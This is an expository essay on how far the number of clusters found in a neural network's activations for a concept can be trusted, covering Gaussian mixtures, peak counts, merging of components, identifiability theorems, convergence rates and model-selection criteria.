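# How many clusters a learned concept has, and how far the count can be trusted

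## What it means to say that a concept has several clusters

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers look for human concepts, such as "violence" or "gender", in the numbers a network computes. Many methods assume that a network stores each concept in one place or along one direction. Some researchers report instead that a single concept occupies several separate regions, which they interpret as narrower meanings within it. They count these regions using cluster analysis, a branch of statistics that sorts objects into groups without labels given in advance.

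*Gaussian Core LoRA* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of components for seven kinds of unsafe content in an image generator, including three for "hate" and five for "violence". Each component is a bell-shaped distribution in a statistical model of 1,000 prompts per concept. The five components for "violence" may correspond to five kinds of violence that the network represents separately, or they may together cover a single group with an irregular shape.

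A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An auditor assessing one might want to know how many clusters a dangerous concept has, because a filter that catches three forms of the concept could still miss a fourth.

### How examples become points

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, called the activation, which often has a thousand or more entries. These entries serve as coordinates, so each activation is a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

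*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept as a variable with a set of possible labels, such as gender or profession. A count of subconcepts covers only the inputs that share one label, such as all the prompts that a person would call violent. The researcher collects these inputs, runs them through the network, records the activations and reduces each input to one point. There is no standard method for any of these steps.

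Gong and colleagues built each prompt by filling a template with a subject ("two people") and a modifier ("in a violent confrontation"). The text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns a prompt into vectors, produced one vector per token, and they averaged these into one point per prompt. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points vary most, and kept just enough directions to account for 95% of the variance.

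In *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, Haket and Daniels (2024) took 24 words from recordings of everyday British conversation and passed each occurrence, with its surrounding tokens, to BERT, an early and widely used language model. They treated the last layer's vector for the word as a point and, for nearly every word, used PCA to reduce the points to two dimensions. With this procedure, they found five clusters for "duty" and four for "planet". A standard score of cluster separation was lowest with four tokens on either side of the word and highest with about 40, the setting they adopted.

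A point can represent one use of a word or the average of a whole prompt, and the space it lies in can have two dimensions or many. There may also be no single right space in which to count clusters. Naowarat and colleagues used two methods to find the part of BERT's activation space that encodes a person's gender in short biographies. Each method found a subspace from which a simple classifier could recover gender as well as it could from the full space. With one of the methods, though, much of the gender information also remained outside the subspace. The network holds this information redundantly, and they warn that conclusions about a concept's structure in one subspace may not hold in another. A cluster count is one such conclusion.

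### The mixture model and how to fit it

Most of the counts in question come from a Gaussian mixture model. It describes the density of points at a location x as a weighted sum of K Gaussian distributions:

p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + π₂ N(x; μ₂, Σ₂) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

Here N(x; μₖ, Σₖ) is the Gaussian density with mean μₖ, which fixes its centre, and covariance matrix Σₖ, which fixes its width and tilt. The weights πₖ are positive and add up to one. In d dimensions a full covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. As d grows, this soon becomes too many to estimate reliably from the data, so analysts often restrict the matrix. A diagonal matrix has only d free entries and allows only ellipses aligned with the axes. A mixture of factor analyzers also allows tilt, but only in a few directions.

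Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, gives a second way to read the same formula. In this reading, a group k is first picked with probability πₖ, and then x is drawn from that group's Gaussian. The analyst sees x but not the group label. Both readings give exactly the same distribution. Green warns that the two-step reading tempts people to draw conclusions about the hidden labels even when they adopted the mixture only as a convenient formula for a density.

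To fit the model, the analyst looks for the weights, means and covariances that maximise the likelihood of the observed points. No formula gives them directly because the likelihood is a product of sums, so the usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps.

In the expectation step, EM computes for every point xᵢ and every component k the responsibility

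rᵢₖ = πₖ N(xᵢ; μₖ, Σₖ) / p(xᵢ),

which is the probability, under the current parameters, that component k produced the point. In the maximisation step, it re-estimates each component from all the points, with the responsibilities as weights. The new μₖ is the weighted average of the points, the new Σₖ is their weighted covariance, and the new πₖ is the average responsibility of component k. A round of the two steps never lowers the likelihood, and the procedure stops when the gains become negligible or a limit on rounds runs out. It may stop at a solution that is merely better than its neighbours, in which case the result depends on the starting guess.

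EM fits the number of components, K, that the analyst specifies, whether or not the data contain any groups. Choosing K therefore requires a separate criterion for comparing the fits at different values.

Responsibilities measure only how likely each component is relative to the others, so a point far from every component can still be assigned to one with confidence. For example, if two components on a line have equal weights, means at 0 and 4, and a standard deviation of 1, each has a responsibility of one half for a point at x = 2. The component at 0 has a responsibility of 0.98 at x = 1, and of 1 to many decimal places at x = −20, although the point at −20 is twenty standard deviations from that component's centre and almost certainly belongs to neither. Gong and colleagues found that harmless prompts could be confidently assigned to a component of an unsafe concept in this way, and they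 added a separate check on distance to screen such prompts out.

K-means is an older and simpler procedure with no probability model. The analyst fixes k, and the algorithm searches for the k centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Like EM, it alternates between two steps, assigning each point wholly to its nearest centre and then moving each centre to the mean of its points. EM becomes k-means when all components have equal weights and share one spherical covariance that shrinks towards zero. The k-means objective therefore favours round groups of similar width. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) points out that the criterion heavily penalises large distances within a cluster and does not measure whether gaps separate the clusters.

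### Components, modes, clusters and subconcepts

A component is one of the K distributions in the mixture formula. A mode is a local peak of the density p. A cluster is a set of data points that a stated method groups together, so it depends on both the data set and the method. A subconcept, if the concept has any, is a narrower meaning within it that the network represents separately from the others. Published work sometimes mixes these terms. Gong and colleagues call their components "latent modes", but the number they report is K, which may differ from the number of peaks.

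The simplest case in which the number of components differs from the number of peaks is a mixture of two Gaussians on a line, with equal weights, the same standard deviation σ, and means at −δ and +δ. By symmetry, the midpoint is either a peak or the bottom of a valley. The second derivative of the density there has the same sign as δ² − σ², so the mixture has one peak when δ is at most σ, and two only when the means are more than 2σ apart. Améndola, Engström and Haase (2017), in *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*, trace the exact condition to papers from 1953 and 1964. When the means are 2σ apart, the Gaussians overlap so much that an analyst who knew both distributions perfectly would still assign 16% of the points to the wrong one.

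Unequal weights push the threshold up. Améndola and colleagues give a distance below which a mixture of two Gaussians with weights α and 1 − α and a common σ is certain to have one peak:

2σ √(1 + |log α − log(1 − α)| / 2)

For a component that holds a tenth of the points, this is about 2.9σ, so a rare subconcept can sit well to one side of a common one without producing a separate peak.

Two Gaussian components can be distinct even when they have the same mean, as long as their variances differ. Their mixture has only one peak, a sharp spike on a broad base. Chacón (2016), in *Mixture model modal clustering*, uses this case to show that counting components can reveal structure that counting peaks misses. If the data really come from two such populations, the mixture model can recover both.

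The same sensitivity can produce too many clusters when the true groups are not Gaussian. Chacón drew 500 points from one skewed distribution with a single peak. A Gaussian mixture needed three components to fit them, so counting each component as a cluster gives three clusters for one population. He reports the same effect in data on 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. The best Gaussian mixture has three components, but the fitted density shows only two dense regions, and the best fit has two components when they are skewed instead of Gaussian.

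In two or more dimensions, a mixture can also have more peaks than Gaussians. On a line, a mixture of K Gaussians has at most K peaks, and *On Mixtures of Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Densities* (2026) remarks that it is natural to expect the same limit everywhere. Améndola and colleagues give a two-dimensional counterexample with two elongated Gaussians. One is centred at (1, 0) and stretched along the horizontal axis, and the other is centred at (0, 1) and stretched along the vertical axis. Each has variance 1 along its length and 0.1 across it. The mixture has a peak near each centre and a third near the origin, where the two ridges cross. Both covariance matrices are diagonal, so the restriction that Gong and colleagues placed on their model does not rule out such peaks. In d dimensions, a mixture of two Gaussians can have up to d + 1 peaks.

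Giving the components equal covariances reduces the number of excess peaks but doesn't always eliminate them. Three round Gaussians at the corners of an equilateral triangle can have a fourth peak in the middle, for a narrow range of widths. Okahara and Kobayashi (2026), in *Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Components Have at Most Four Modes*, proved that four is the maximum for three components with a common covariance, in any number of dimensions from two upwards. The best earlier bound was eight. They also showed that a fourth peak requires the means to form an acute triangle when the space is rescaled to make the components round. The number of components, K, is therefore not an upper limit on the number of peaks. Chacón judges that in practice it is much more common to have more components than peaks, and that finding a mixture with more peaks than components takes a careful search of the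 parameters.

Counting Gaussian components and counting density peaks both fail on a ring of points. A single Gaussian fitted to the ring has its centre in the hole, where there are no points. A mixture fits better by laying short, elongated Gaussians end to end along the curve. If the ring has radius R and thickness s, a straight piece stays inside the band for a length of roughly √(8Rs), so going round takes about 2.2 √(R/s) pieces, or about seven when the radius is ten times the thickness and about 22 when it is a hundred times. This number reflects how curved and how thin the ring is. A perfectly even ring has no separate peaks, only a circular ridge. Yet it is one connected group by any ordinary standard. A definition that Chacón credits to the statistician John Hartigan captures this connectedness by fixing a density level and counting the connected pieces of the region where the density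 exceeds it.

*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) shows how several of these counts can differ for one distribution, a mixture of five Gaussians in the plane, two of which share a centre. The density has five components, four modes and, with a suitable cut-off, three connected regions of high density. K-means with k = 5 also returns five clusters, but they don't match the five components, because it splits the widest component and merges small neighbouring ones. Even though the distribution is known exactly, with no sampling error or doubt about the model, there are at least three defensible answers to how many clusters it has.

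### What would make a number of clusters true

One response is that the true number of clusters is a fact about how the data arose: every point has a hidden category, and the right K is the number of categories. This idea is as old as mixture modelling. In 1893 the biologist Walter Weldon noticed that a histogram of body proportions in female shore crabs was lopsided, and he suspected that the population was splitting into two. Karl Pearson fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to the measurements in 1894. Green reports that statisticians later distinguished direct applications of mixtures, where the components stand for real subgroups, from indirect ones, where the components are only building blocks for a curve. Pearson meant his mixture as a direct application. A count of subconcepts is also a direct application, or at least its readers take it for one.

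This view has two advantages. The analyst's count can be wrong, and a method can be tested by generating points from a known number of groups and checking whether it recovers that number. Hennig calls aims of this sort "realist" and does not dismiss them, but he points out that there is seldom only one set of real categories. For instance, men and women are real categories, but a survey of attitudes may show no clusters that correspond to them, and the same people also belong to other real categories.

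A prompt built from a template has a subject phrase, a modifier phrase and the template itself. All three are part of how the prompt was generated, so an analyst who wants the true number of hidden categories could count any of them. If a fit has five components, the fit alone doesn't show whether they correspond to kinds of violence, kinds of people in the picture or ways of phrasing the request.

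Hennig also objects that true components are well defined only if the mixture model holds exactly, and statisticians do not believe that it ever does. A density that differs very slightly from a mixture of K Gaussians can be closely approximated by a mixture with more, and quite different, components, yet telling it apart from the K-component mixture would take an enormous sample. Counting peaks instead does not solve the problem, because for any distribution with a given number of peaks, there are others with arbitrarily many more that no amount of data could distinguish from it.

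A number of clusters can instead be correct relative to a purpose. Hennig calls an aim "constructive" when a researcher divides the data because the division will be useful, whether or not a real difference lies behind it. He lists thirteen desirable properties of clusters, including small distances inside each cluster, gaps between clusters, stability, similar sizes and a good fit to a Gaussian shape, and notes that they conflict. For example, a connected region of high density can contain points that are very far apart. Someone who wants to show one typical image per cluster needs every member to lie near the centre, but a biologist delimiting species does not, because a species can vary widely. Hennig therefore considers k-means a poor choice for delimiting species.

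Neglecting the purpose of clustering has caused some problems in medical research. Seth, Lone and colleagues (2025), in *What do we mean when we say we are clustering multimorbidity?*, looked at research on patients who have several long-term conditions at once. Some studies group the conditions and others group the patients, often without acknowledging the choice, and they arrive at different clusters under the same name. Seth and colleagues recommend making such choices according to the intended use. *ERICA* (2026), which describes a platform for testing whether clusterings replicate, acknowledges that the definition of a cluster is ambiguous and that a data set usually has more than one credible number of groups.

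Hennig argues that the purpose determines the criterion and the data then constrain the result, so the count is not arbitrary. He borrows the philosopher Hasok Chang's idea that reality is whatever is not subject to one's will. Once analysts have defined clusters as connected regions above a certain density, they can no longer choose how many there are.

Hennig's argument seems right for densities, and without it, it is hard to say how many clusters there are in the example with five components, four modes and three regions. But it does not settle how many subconcepts a concept has. Someone who compresses activations to save storage can use whichever K compresses best, but the claim that a network distinguishes five kinds of violence is about the network, and is true or false whatever the count is for. Hennig's argument does show that the density of the points cannot establish such a claim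 by itself. The analyst also has to say how a subconcept would appear in the activations, and give some reason to expect this.

### Merging components after the fit

Statisticians deal with surplus mixture components by first fitting as many Gaussians as the density needs, then combining the components that belong together. The review *Model-based Clustering* (2018) describes the second stage as another cluster analysis, applied to the fitted components instead of the data points.

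*Combining Mixture Components for Clustering* (Baudry, Raftery and colleagues, 2010) describes a widely used method for merging mixture components into clusters. The method first chooses the number of components, K, with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a model by its fit minus a penalty for each parameter. It then measures how uncertain the assignments are by their entropy, the sum of −rᵢₖ log rᵢₖ over all points and clusters. Entropy is zero when every point belongs to one cluster with certainty, and it grows as responsibilities spread across clusters. At each step, the method merges the pair of clusters that leaves the lowest entropy, adding their responsibilities together, until one cluster remains. This yields one clustering for every number of clusters from K down to 1.

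Baudry and colleagues' first example has 600 points from six Gaussians in the plane. Four of the Gaussians form two crosses, and the other two are tilted ellipses. With full covariance matrices, BIC correctly selected six components. Merging joined the arms of each cross to give four clusters, with only three points assigned to the wrong cluster. When they reanalysed the same points with only diagonal covariances, BIC selected ten components, because it took three axis-aligned Gaussians to cover each tilted ellipse. Merging reduced these to almost the same four clusters. Restricting the shape of the Gaussians thus changed the number of components but not the number of clusters.

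Gong and colleagues imposed the same restriction. PCA only partly softens it, because PCA removes correlations across the whole set of points but can leave individual groups tilted. Some of the five components of "violence" could therefore be fragments of one tilted group, and we can't tell from the count alone.

Merging mixture components doesn't change the fitted density, so the likelihood is the same for ten clusters as for four, and no ordinary statistical test can choose between them. Baudry and colleagues suggest looking for a bend in the plot of entropy against the number of clusters. In the run with diagonal covariances, the plot bent at eight and again, less clearly, at four, and their automatic rule returned six, halfway between the two. Hennig (2010), in *Methods for merging Gaussian mixture components*, says that the merging problem is not statistically identifiable. The distribution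 of the data does not determine its solution, and any algorithm for it has to rest on what he calls "subjective cluster concepts".

He distinguishes two such concepts. The first puts components in one cluster if their combined density has a single peak. The second does so if points from one component would too often be assigned to the other by mistake. R Documentation's *mergenormals*, the manual page for his software, lists several variants of each. The two concepts can give different counts. For example, two equal Gaussians whose means are 2.5σ apart have two peaks, so the peak rule keeps them separate, but about 11% of their points would go to the wrong component, so a misassignment rule with a 5% limit would merge them. Chacón proposes a quick form of the peak rule that works in many dimensions. It climbs the density from each component's mean to a peak, then merges all components whose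 climbs end at the same peak.

Critics of merging point out that a merged cluster can only be a union of components from the first fit, so mistakes in that fit carry over. *Identifying Mixtures of Mixtures Using Bayesian Estimation* (2015) demonstrates this on measurements of athletes' body fat and lean mass. The first fit had three components, and merging the smallest into a neighbour produced two poorly separated clusters. A model that describes each cluster as a mixture from the start also found two clusters, but they were well separated. An auditor could not have told the two results apart by the number of clusters alone. *Mixture Model Averaging for Clustering* (2012) cites several comparisons in which mixtures with more flexible components did better than merged Gaussians. *Dendrogram of mixing measures* (2024) develops a different form of merging, which replaces each merged pair with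 a single new Gaussian, changing the density at every step, and records the sequence as a tree.

In their last example, Baudry and colleagues analysed blood cells from a transplant patient with graft-versus-host disease and from a control patient. For the patient with the disease, BIC selected twelve components and merging suggested nine clusters. At eight, a cell population that immunologists regard as distinct was absorbed into a larger one. For the control, BIC selected ten components and the automatic rule gave six clusters, but Baudry and colleagues kept merging until they had three, because only then did the result agree with earlier findings about which cells a control sample should lack. They knew where to stop because immunologists had already sorted these cells by other means. An analyst who merges the components of "violence" in a text encoder has no such earlier classification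 to check against.

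## When the data determine the number of components

The number of clusters after merging depends on what the analyst counts as a cluster, but the data can determine the number of Gaussian components before merging. If activations follow a finite Gaussian mixture, their distribution determines the weights, means and covariances, and therefore the number of components, K. Statisticians call this identifiability. It is a property of the distribution, which an analyst could know exactly only from an unlimited sample.

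### The classical theorems

Take a family of component densities f(x; θ), where θ stands for the parameters of one component. For a Gaussian, these are its mean and covariance. Suppose that two finite mixtures from the family have the same density at every x:

π₁ f(x; θ₁) + … + π_K f(x; θ_K) = π′₁ f(x; θ′₁) + … + π′_L f(x; θ′_L)

All weights are positive, and no θ occurs twice on the same side. The family is identifiable if this equation implies that K = L and that both sides have the same components with the same weights, possibly in a different order. The order doesn't matter because all 120 ways to number five components give the same density. *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) calls learning K ill posed when the family lacks this property.

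For some simple families of distributions, even unlimited data can't determine the number of components. For example, a uniform distribution from 0 to 2 is identical to an equal mixture of one from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 2, so it can be described as having either one component or two.

The systematic study of the problem began with *Identifiability of Mixtures* (Teicher, 1961), which proved identifiability for one-parameter families that are closed under addition, such as the Poisson distributions. *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* (Teicher, 1963) then proved it for finite mixtures of Gaussians on a line. The result does not extend to infinite mixtures, because a Gaussian with variance 2 is also a continuous blend of infinitely many Gaussians with variance 1, whose means follow a Gaussian with variance 1.

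In 1968, Sidney Yakowitz and John Spragins extended the result to Gaussians in any number of dimensions. *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures* (Yakowitz, 1969) summarises their criterion, which is that a family is identifiable exactly when its members are linearly independent. Linear independence means that a weighted sum of finitely many different members, with positive or negative weights, is zero everywhere only if all the weights are zero. If two different mixtures had the same density, subtracting one from the other would give a sum that is zero everywhere but has some nonzero weights.

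In one dimension, the tails show why the density of a Gaussian mixture determines its number of components, K. Far enough to the right, the component with the largest variance outweighs all the others, or the one with the larger mean if two variances tie. The density there determines that component's variance, mean and weight. The component can then be subtracted and the process repeated until nothing is left, and the number of rounds is K. But this procedure needs exact values of the density in regions where an ordinary sample has no points.

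### Components of any shape

The theorem depends on knowing the shape of the components. Without that knowledge, the same distribution can be split into two components in many ways. *Uniform Consistency in Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2021) points out that, for any region E, a distribution is a mixture of itself restricted to E and itself restricted to everything else. For example, cutting a single Gaussian at its mean gives two half-Gaussians with weight one half each, and cutting it anywhere else gives another pair.

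Forbidding such jagged pieces does not help much. *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering* (2018) describes a mixture of three Gaussians that is also a mixture of two components with thin, Gaussian-like tails. It can be split this way in three ways, because joining any two of the Gaussians produces such a component. For the same reason, the data do not determine which Gaussians to merge.

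The data can also determine the number of components under other assumptions, such as that the components are symmetric or far enough apart. *Nonparametric Analysis of Finite Mixtures* (2018) uses a covariate, a second quantity measured alongside each point. If the components' means respond differently to the covariate, the data determine the number of components under further conditions, none of which concern the components' shape. An auditor who writes the prompts could build in a covariate, for example by varying how graphic the wording is.

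*Learning Mixtures of Nonparametric and Convolutional Measures on Effectively Low-dimensional Affine Spaces* (2026) considers high-dimensional data whose components lie in flat subspaces, such as lines and planes, with an unrestricted density within each. Any component can still be split into several, but the smallest number of components that reproduces the data is unique. The proof extracts these components one at a time, starting with the subspace of lowest dimension. This works because two different flat subspaces meet only in a lower-dimensional set, such as the line where two planes cross, which carries no probability. An analyst could apply this result to subconcepts only with some reason to think that each occupies its own subspace.

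### One component too many

Even in an identifiable family, the parameters are not unique when an analyst fits more components than the data have. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) describes the two trivial ways this happens, which are that an extra component has zero weight or duplicates an existing one.

Suppose the data come from a single standard Gaussian, and the analyst fits a mixture π N(μ₁, 1) + (1 − π) N(μ₂, 1). If π = 1 and μ₁ = 0, the second component has no weight, so μ₂ can take any value. Likewise, if π = 0 and μ₂ = 0, μ₁ can take any value. If μ₁ = μ₂ = 0, the components coincide, so π can take any value. The parameters that give the true distribution therefore form three lines instead of a single point.

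Ordinary likelihood theory assumes one true parameter value, away from the boundary of the allowed range, from which the likelihood falls off in every direction. Under those conditions, twice the gain in log-likelihood from unnecessary parameters follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. In the example, the likelihood is flat along the three lines, and even the number of extra parameters is unclear, because setting π = 1 is one restriction but also makes μ₂ meaningless. The usual derivation of BIC relies on the same conditions.

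In a real fit, the surplus component may have a small weight and sit almost anywhere, have a large weight and sit almost on top of a true component, or fall somewhere in between. *Dendrogram of mixing measures* notes that the first two behaviours make inference difficult. If the fifth component of "violence" has a tiny weight or is close to the fourth, the model could have one component too many.

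### Identifiable but hard to estimate

An equal mixture of N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.5, 1) has a single peak because the means are only one standard deviation apart. It has exactly two components by Teicher's theorem. The best single Gaussian approximation has the same mean, 0, and the same variance, 1.25. Both densities are symmetric, so the first moment in which they differ is the fourth, which is 4.56 for the mixture and 4.69 for the Gaussian.

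The natural unit for comparing the two is the nat, the unit of log-likelihood when logarithms are natural. A difference of one nat means that the data are e, or about 2.7, times as probable under one model as under the other. Numerical integration gives an average advantage for the true mixture of 0.00015 nats per point. Gathering 10 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 22,000 to 1, therefore takes about 67,000 points. (An approximation that uses only the fourth moment gives 0.00013 nats and 75,000 points.)

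Gong and colleagues used 1,000 prompts per concept. With that many points, the expected advantage is only 0.15 nats, and the sampling noise is more than three times as large. Nearly four samples in ten would therefore favour the single Gaussian, even if the analyst knew both candidate densities exactly. Subconcepts may lie further apart in their high-dimensional data, but a separation this small would be undetectable.

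The number of points needed depends strongly on the distance between the means. It falls to about 1,000 when the means are two standard deviations apart, the distance at which the density is about to split into two peaks, and rises to about ten million when they are half a standard deviation apart.

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the width of the components. When the variance is free, one slightly wider Gaussian matches a mixture of two narrower ones almost perfectly. If the analyst knew that every component had variance 1, the only single-Gaussian alternative would be N(0, 1), which fits much worse, and about 740 points would be enough in the original example.

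The known rates of convergence follow the same pattern. They describe how fast the error in the estimated components shrinks as the sample size n grows, for a fixed true mixture and ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Fitted model | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct number of components | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Too many components, covariance known | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
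| One too many, means and covariances unknown | n^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| Two too many, means and covariances unknown | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |

*Dendrogram of mixing measures* gives the first two rates. The last two come from *Identifiability and optimal rates of convergence for parameters of multiple types* (2015), which calls the result a "sober caution" against fitting many more Gaussians than necessary. The close-components example explains the exponent of one eighth. When the means are at ±δ for small δ, the advantage of the true mixture is about δ⁸/12 nats per point. A sample of n points can reveal the split only if nδ⁸ is reasonably large, so the smallest detectable δ shrinks like n^(−1/8).

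These rates can be optimistic, because the constants in front of them depend on the true mixture and can be arbitrarily large. *Uniform Convergence Rates for Maximum Likelihood Estimation under Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) reports a worst-case result by Philippe Heinrich and Jonas Kahn, who let the true mixture vary. With one surplus component, their rate is n^(−1/6) instead of n^(−1/4), and with two it is n^(−1/10). According to *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (2026), the best achievable worst-case rate for Gaussians with unknown means and covariances is still unknown.

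### Whether the count survives a change of coordinates

An analyst has no reason to prefer one coordinate system for a network's activations over another. Rotating the activations, rescaling them or moving to the next layer gives another description of the same inputs.

With full covariance matrices, K stays the same under any invertible affine map x → Ax + b. The map turns each component N(μ, Σ) into N(Aμ + b, AΣAᵀ), where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. It doesn't change the weights, and distinct components stay distinct. It also shifts the log-likelihood of every model by the same constant, so comparisons between values of K don't change.

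A linear map that discards dimensions, however, can reduce the number of Gaussian components, though it can never increase it. For example, if two components differ only along a direction that PCA drops, they become one. The two-dimensional projections that Haket and Daniels used could therefore have hidden distinct uses of a word.

When the covariance matrices are diagonal, K depends on the choice of axes. If an elongated, axis-aligned Gaussian is rotated by 45 degrees, no finite mixture of axis-aligned Gaussians can reproduce it exactly, because distinct Gaussians are linearly independent. A fit that needed one component before the rotation will then use as many as the sample can support. PCA chooses the axes from the whole set of prompts, so adding or removing a group of prompts can rotate the axes and change the number of diagonal components needed for the remaining prompts.

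K-means also depends on scale. For example, four equal round groups, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, could lie at the corners of a rectangle 10 units wide and 1 unit high. The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and higher is better. It is about 0.9 for two clusters and 0.6 for four, so an analyst would choose two. Shrinking the horizontal axis tenfold changes the scores to about 0.5 for two clusters and 0.8 for four, so the analyst would choose four.

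Nonlinear maps can change K even for full-covariance mixtures. For example, an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1) has two clear peaks, but mapping each x to the point with the same cumulative probability under a standard Gaussian turns the mixture into exactly one standard Gaussian. The map is smooth and reversible, so it loses no information, and the points from the left-hand group still lie almost entirely below zero. The inverse map turns the single Gaussian back into two components.

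The layers of a language model are nonlinear, so a count of five at one layer implies nothing by itself about the count at the next. A continuous, reversible map preserves true gaps, meaning regions of zero probability that separate parts of the distribution, but Gaussian mixtures have no such gaps because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere.

### One concept at several depths

Comparing layers also raises the question of whether a concept visible at two depths is one representation or two. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, followed seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment, through the layers of 35 language models, using 250 pairs of contrasting texts per concept. At each layer, Henry measured the distance between the mean activations of the two sets of texts, divided it by the spread within the sets, and recorded the direction from one mean to the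 other.

The separation often rises and falls more than once through the network. Henry calls each stretch around a peak a concept allocation zone and finds an average of 2.2 per concept and model. This count also depends on the settings. In GPT-2-XL, lowering the threshold for a peak from 10% to 0.5% of the maximum raised the total for the seven concepts from 7 to 10. The first version of the study, in May 2026, gave an average of 3.4. Henry corrected this in August after rebuilding the data.

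In 34 combinations of concept and model, the separation had both a shallow and a deep peak. Henry compared the directions at the two peaks by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and typically about 0.02 for random ones in these spaces. Activations at different depths can be compared this way because each layer adds its output to a running vector, so they share the same axes. The average cosine for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41, so one label corresponds to clearly different directions at different depths. Some of these averages cover as few as four models.

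These could be two separate representations, or one that rotates gradually. A direction that turns by 5 degrees per layer has a cosine of 0.996 with its neighbour, but after 14 layers its cosine with the starting direction is 0.34, well within Henry's range. An abrupt turn between the peaks would be evidence for two representations. In some models, the cosine between adjacent layers fell as low as 0.35 near the low point between peaks. But in a separate check, turns and low points did not reliably coincide, and the August version withdrew an earlier claim of a "phase transition".

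Henry also tested whether the shallow direction reflects individual words and the deep direction reflects their combination. Both directions were almost perpendicular to the vectors for relevant words, with cosines of about 0.02, so the test provided no evidence that the two directions are different kinds of representation. An auditor could defend a count of one or two here.

### What theorems about hidden concepts deliver

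Recent theorems address whether concepts themselves can be recovered without assuming Gaussian components. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, treat each observation as an unknown, smooth and reversible function of hidden variables, one per concept. Each observation also has a known class label, such as "shark" or "turtle", and each class influences some of the concepts. The concepts must be independent of one another given the class.

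The main further assumption is that the classes are diverse enough. For every concept that depends on the class, there must be a set of classes in which exactly one involves that concept and the rest together involve all the other class-dependent concepts. Zheng and colleagues say that dog breeds fail this condition if they all share features such as "barks" and "furry", because comparing the breeds then cannot isolate what distinguishes each one.

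Under these conditions and some technical ones, a fitted model recovers each class-dependent concept if it reproduces the distribution of observations in every class and uses no more links between classes and concepts than the true model. The recovered concepts may be in a different order, and each may differ from the true one by a reversible transformation. In experiments with pictures of clothing, the recovered variables for a pullover included sleeve length and shoulder width.

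The theorem determines the concept variables but not the number of clusters within each one. A reversible transformation can turn two peaks into a single Gaussian, as in the example above, and the two versions are equivalent under the theorem. Gaps where the density is zero would survive the transformation, but Zheng and colleagues exclude them by assuming that densities are positive and domains are connected. Even if the theorem guaranteed that "violence" is a recoverable concept, it would not determine how many kinds of violence there are.

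Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, offer a more general scheme, the latent concept generative model. It combines a distribution over concepts with a rule that gives the distribution of activations for each concept. Under some regularity conditions, the concepts can be ambiguous only up to a renaming or other transformation that keeps both parts within the assumed class of models. In a Gaussian mixture, where the concept is the component's index, only the order of the components remains ambiguous. But this result fixes the number of components in advance, so the guarantee for K is still the one from 1968.

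Squires and Ravikumar also apply the scheme to a model behind sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. If at most s directions are active at once, and every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, the dictionary is unique up to order and scale. They suggest checking this condition after training. An exact check is infeasible for large dictionaries, but there is a quick bound. If c is the largest absolute cosine between two directions, any set of fewer than 1 + 1/c directions is linearly independent.

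This bound is weak for dictionaries of realistic size. Among 16,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.03, so the bound can guarantee uniqueness only if at most 16 entries are active at once. Even a dictionary that passes the check is shown to be unique only among models of this kind, and the activations might not come from such a model.

Other assumptions are harder to check on a real network. An auditor can choose the classes of prompts, and Zheng and colleagues prove that the links between classes and hidden concepts can be recovered without the diversity condition. The auditor could therefore estimate the links and then test for diversity, but would have to trust the remaining assumptions. The auditor cannot directly check that the function from concepts to observations is reversible, because the concepts are hidden. For mixtures, a goodness-of-fit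 test can reject Gaussian components but cannot establish that they are exactly Gaussian, as the theorem requires. Squires and Ravikumar leave open how to reason about identifiability when no model in the assumed class matches the data.

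## How selection criteria choose a number

An analyst who has only a sample usually fits one mixture for each candidate K and compares the fits using a selection criterion.

### Why likelihood alone cannot choose

Likelihood alone never favours fewer components, because an extra component can have zero weight. For the same reason, *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) defines the true number of components as the smallest K whose mixtures include the true distribution.

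For Gaussians with free variances, the likelihood has no maximum. Centring one component on a single data point and shrinking its variance towards zero makes the density at that point grow without limit. Software prevents this by setting a lower bound on the variances.

A larger K is certain to fit the data at least as well only if EM finds the best solution. With only a few random starts, K = 5 can fit better than K = 6 merely because EM got stuck at a poor solution for K = 6. In one analysis in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, Drton and Plummer (2013) ran EM from 5,000 random starts for each K and kept the best result.

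### What each criterion rewards

In the table, ℓ is the maximised log-likelihood, ν the number of free parameters, n the number of points, and E the entropy of the assignments, which also guides the merging of components. For the silhouette, a is a point's mean distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster.

| Criterion | Choose the K that maximises | What it rewards |
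|---|---|---|
| AIC | ℓ − ν | Predicting new points |
| BIC | ℓ − (ν/2) ln n | High probability of the data, averaged over parameter values |
| ICL | ℓ − (ν/2) ln n − E | Good fit with unambiguous assignments |
| Held-out likelihood | Average log p(x) over points left out of the fit | Predicting new points |
| Silhouette | Average of (b − a) / max(a, b) | Compact, well-separated clusters |

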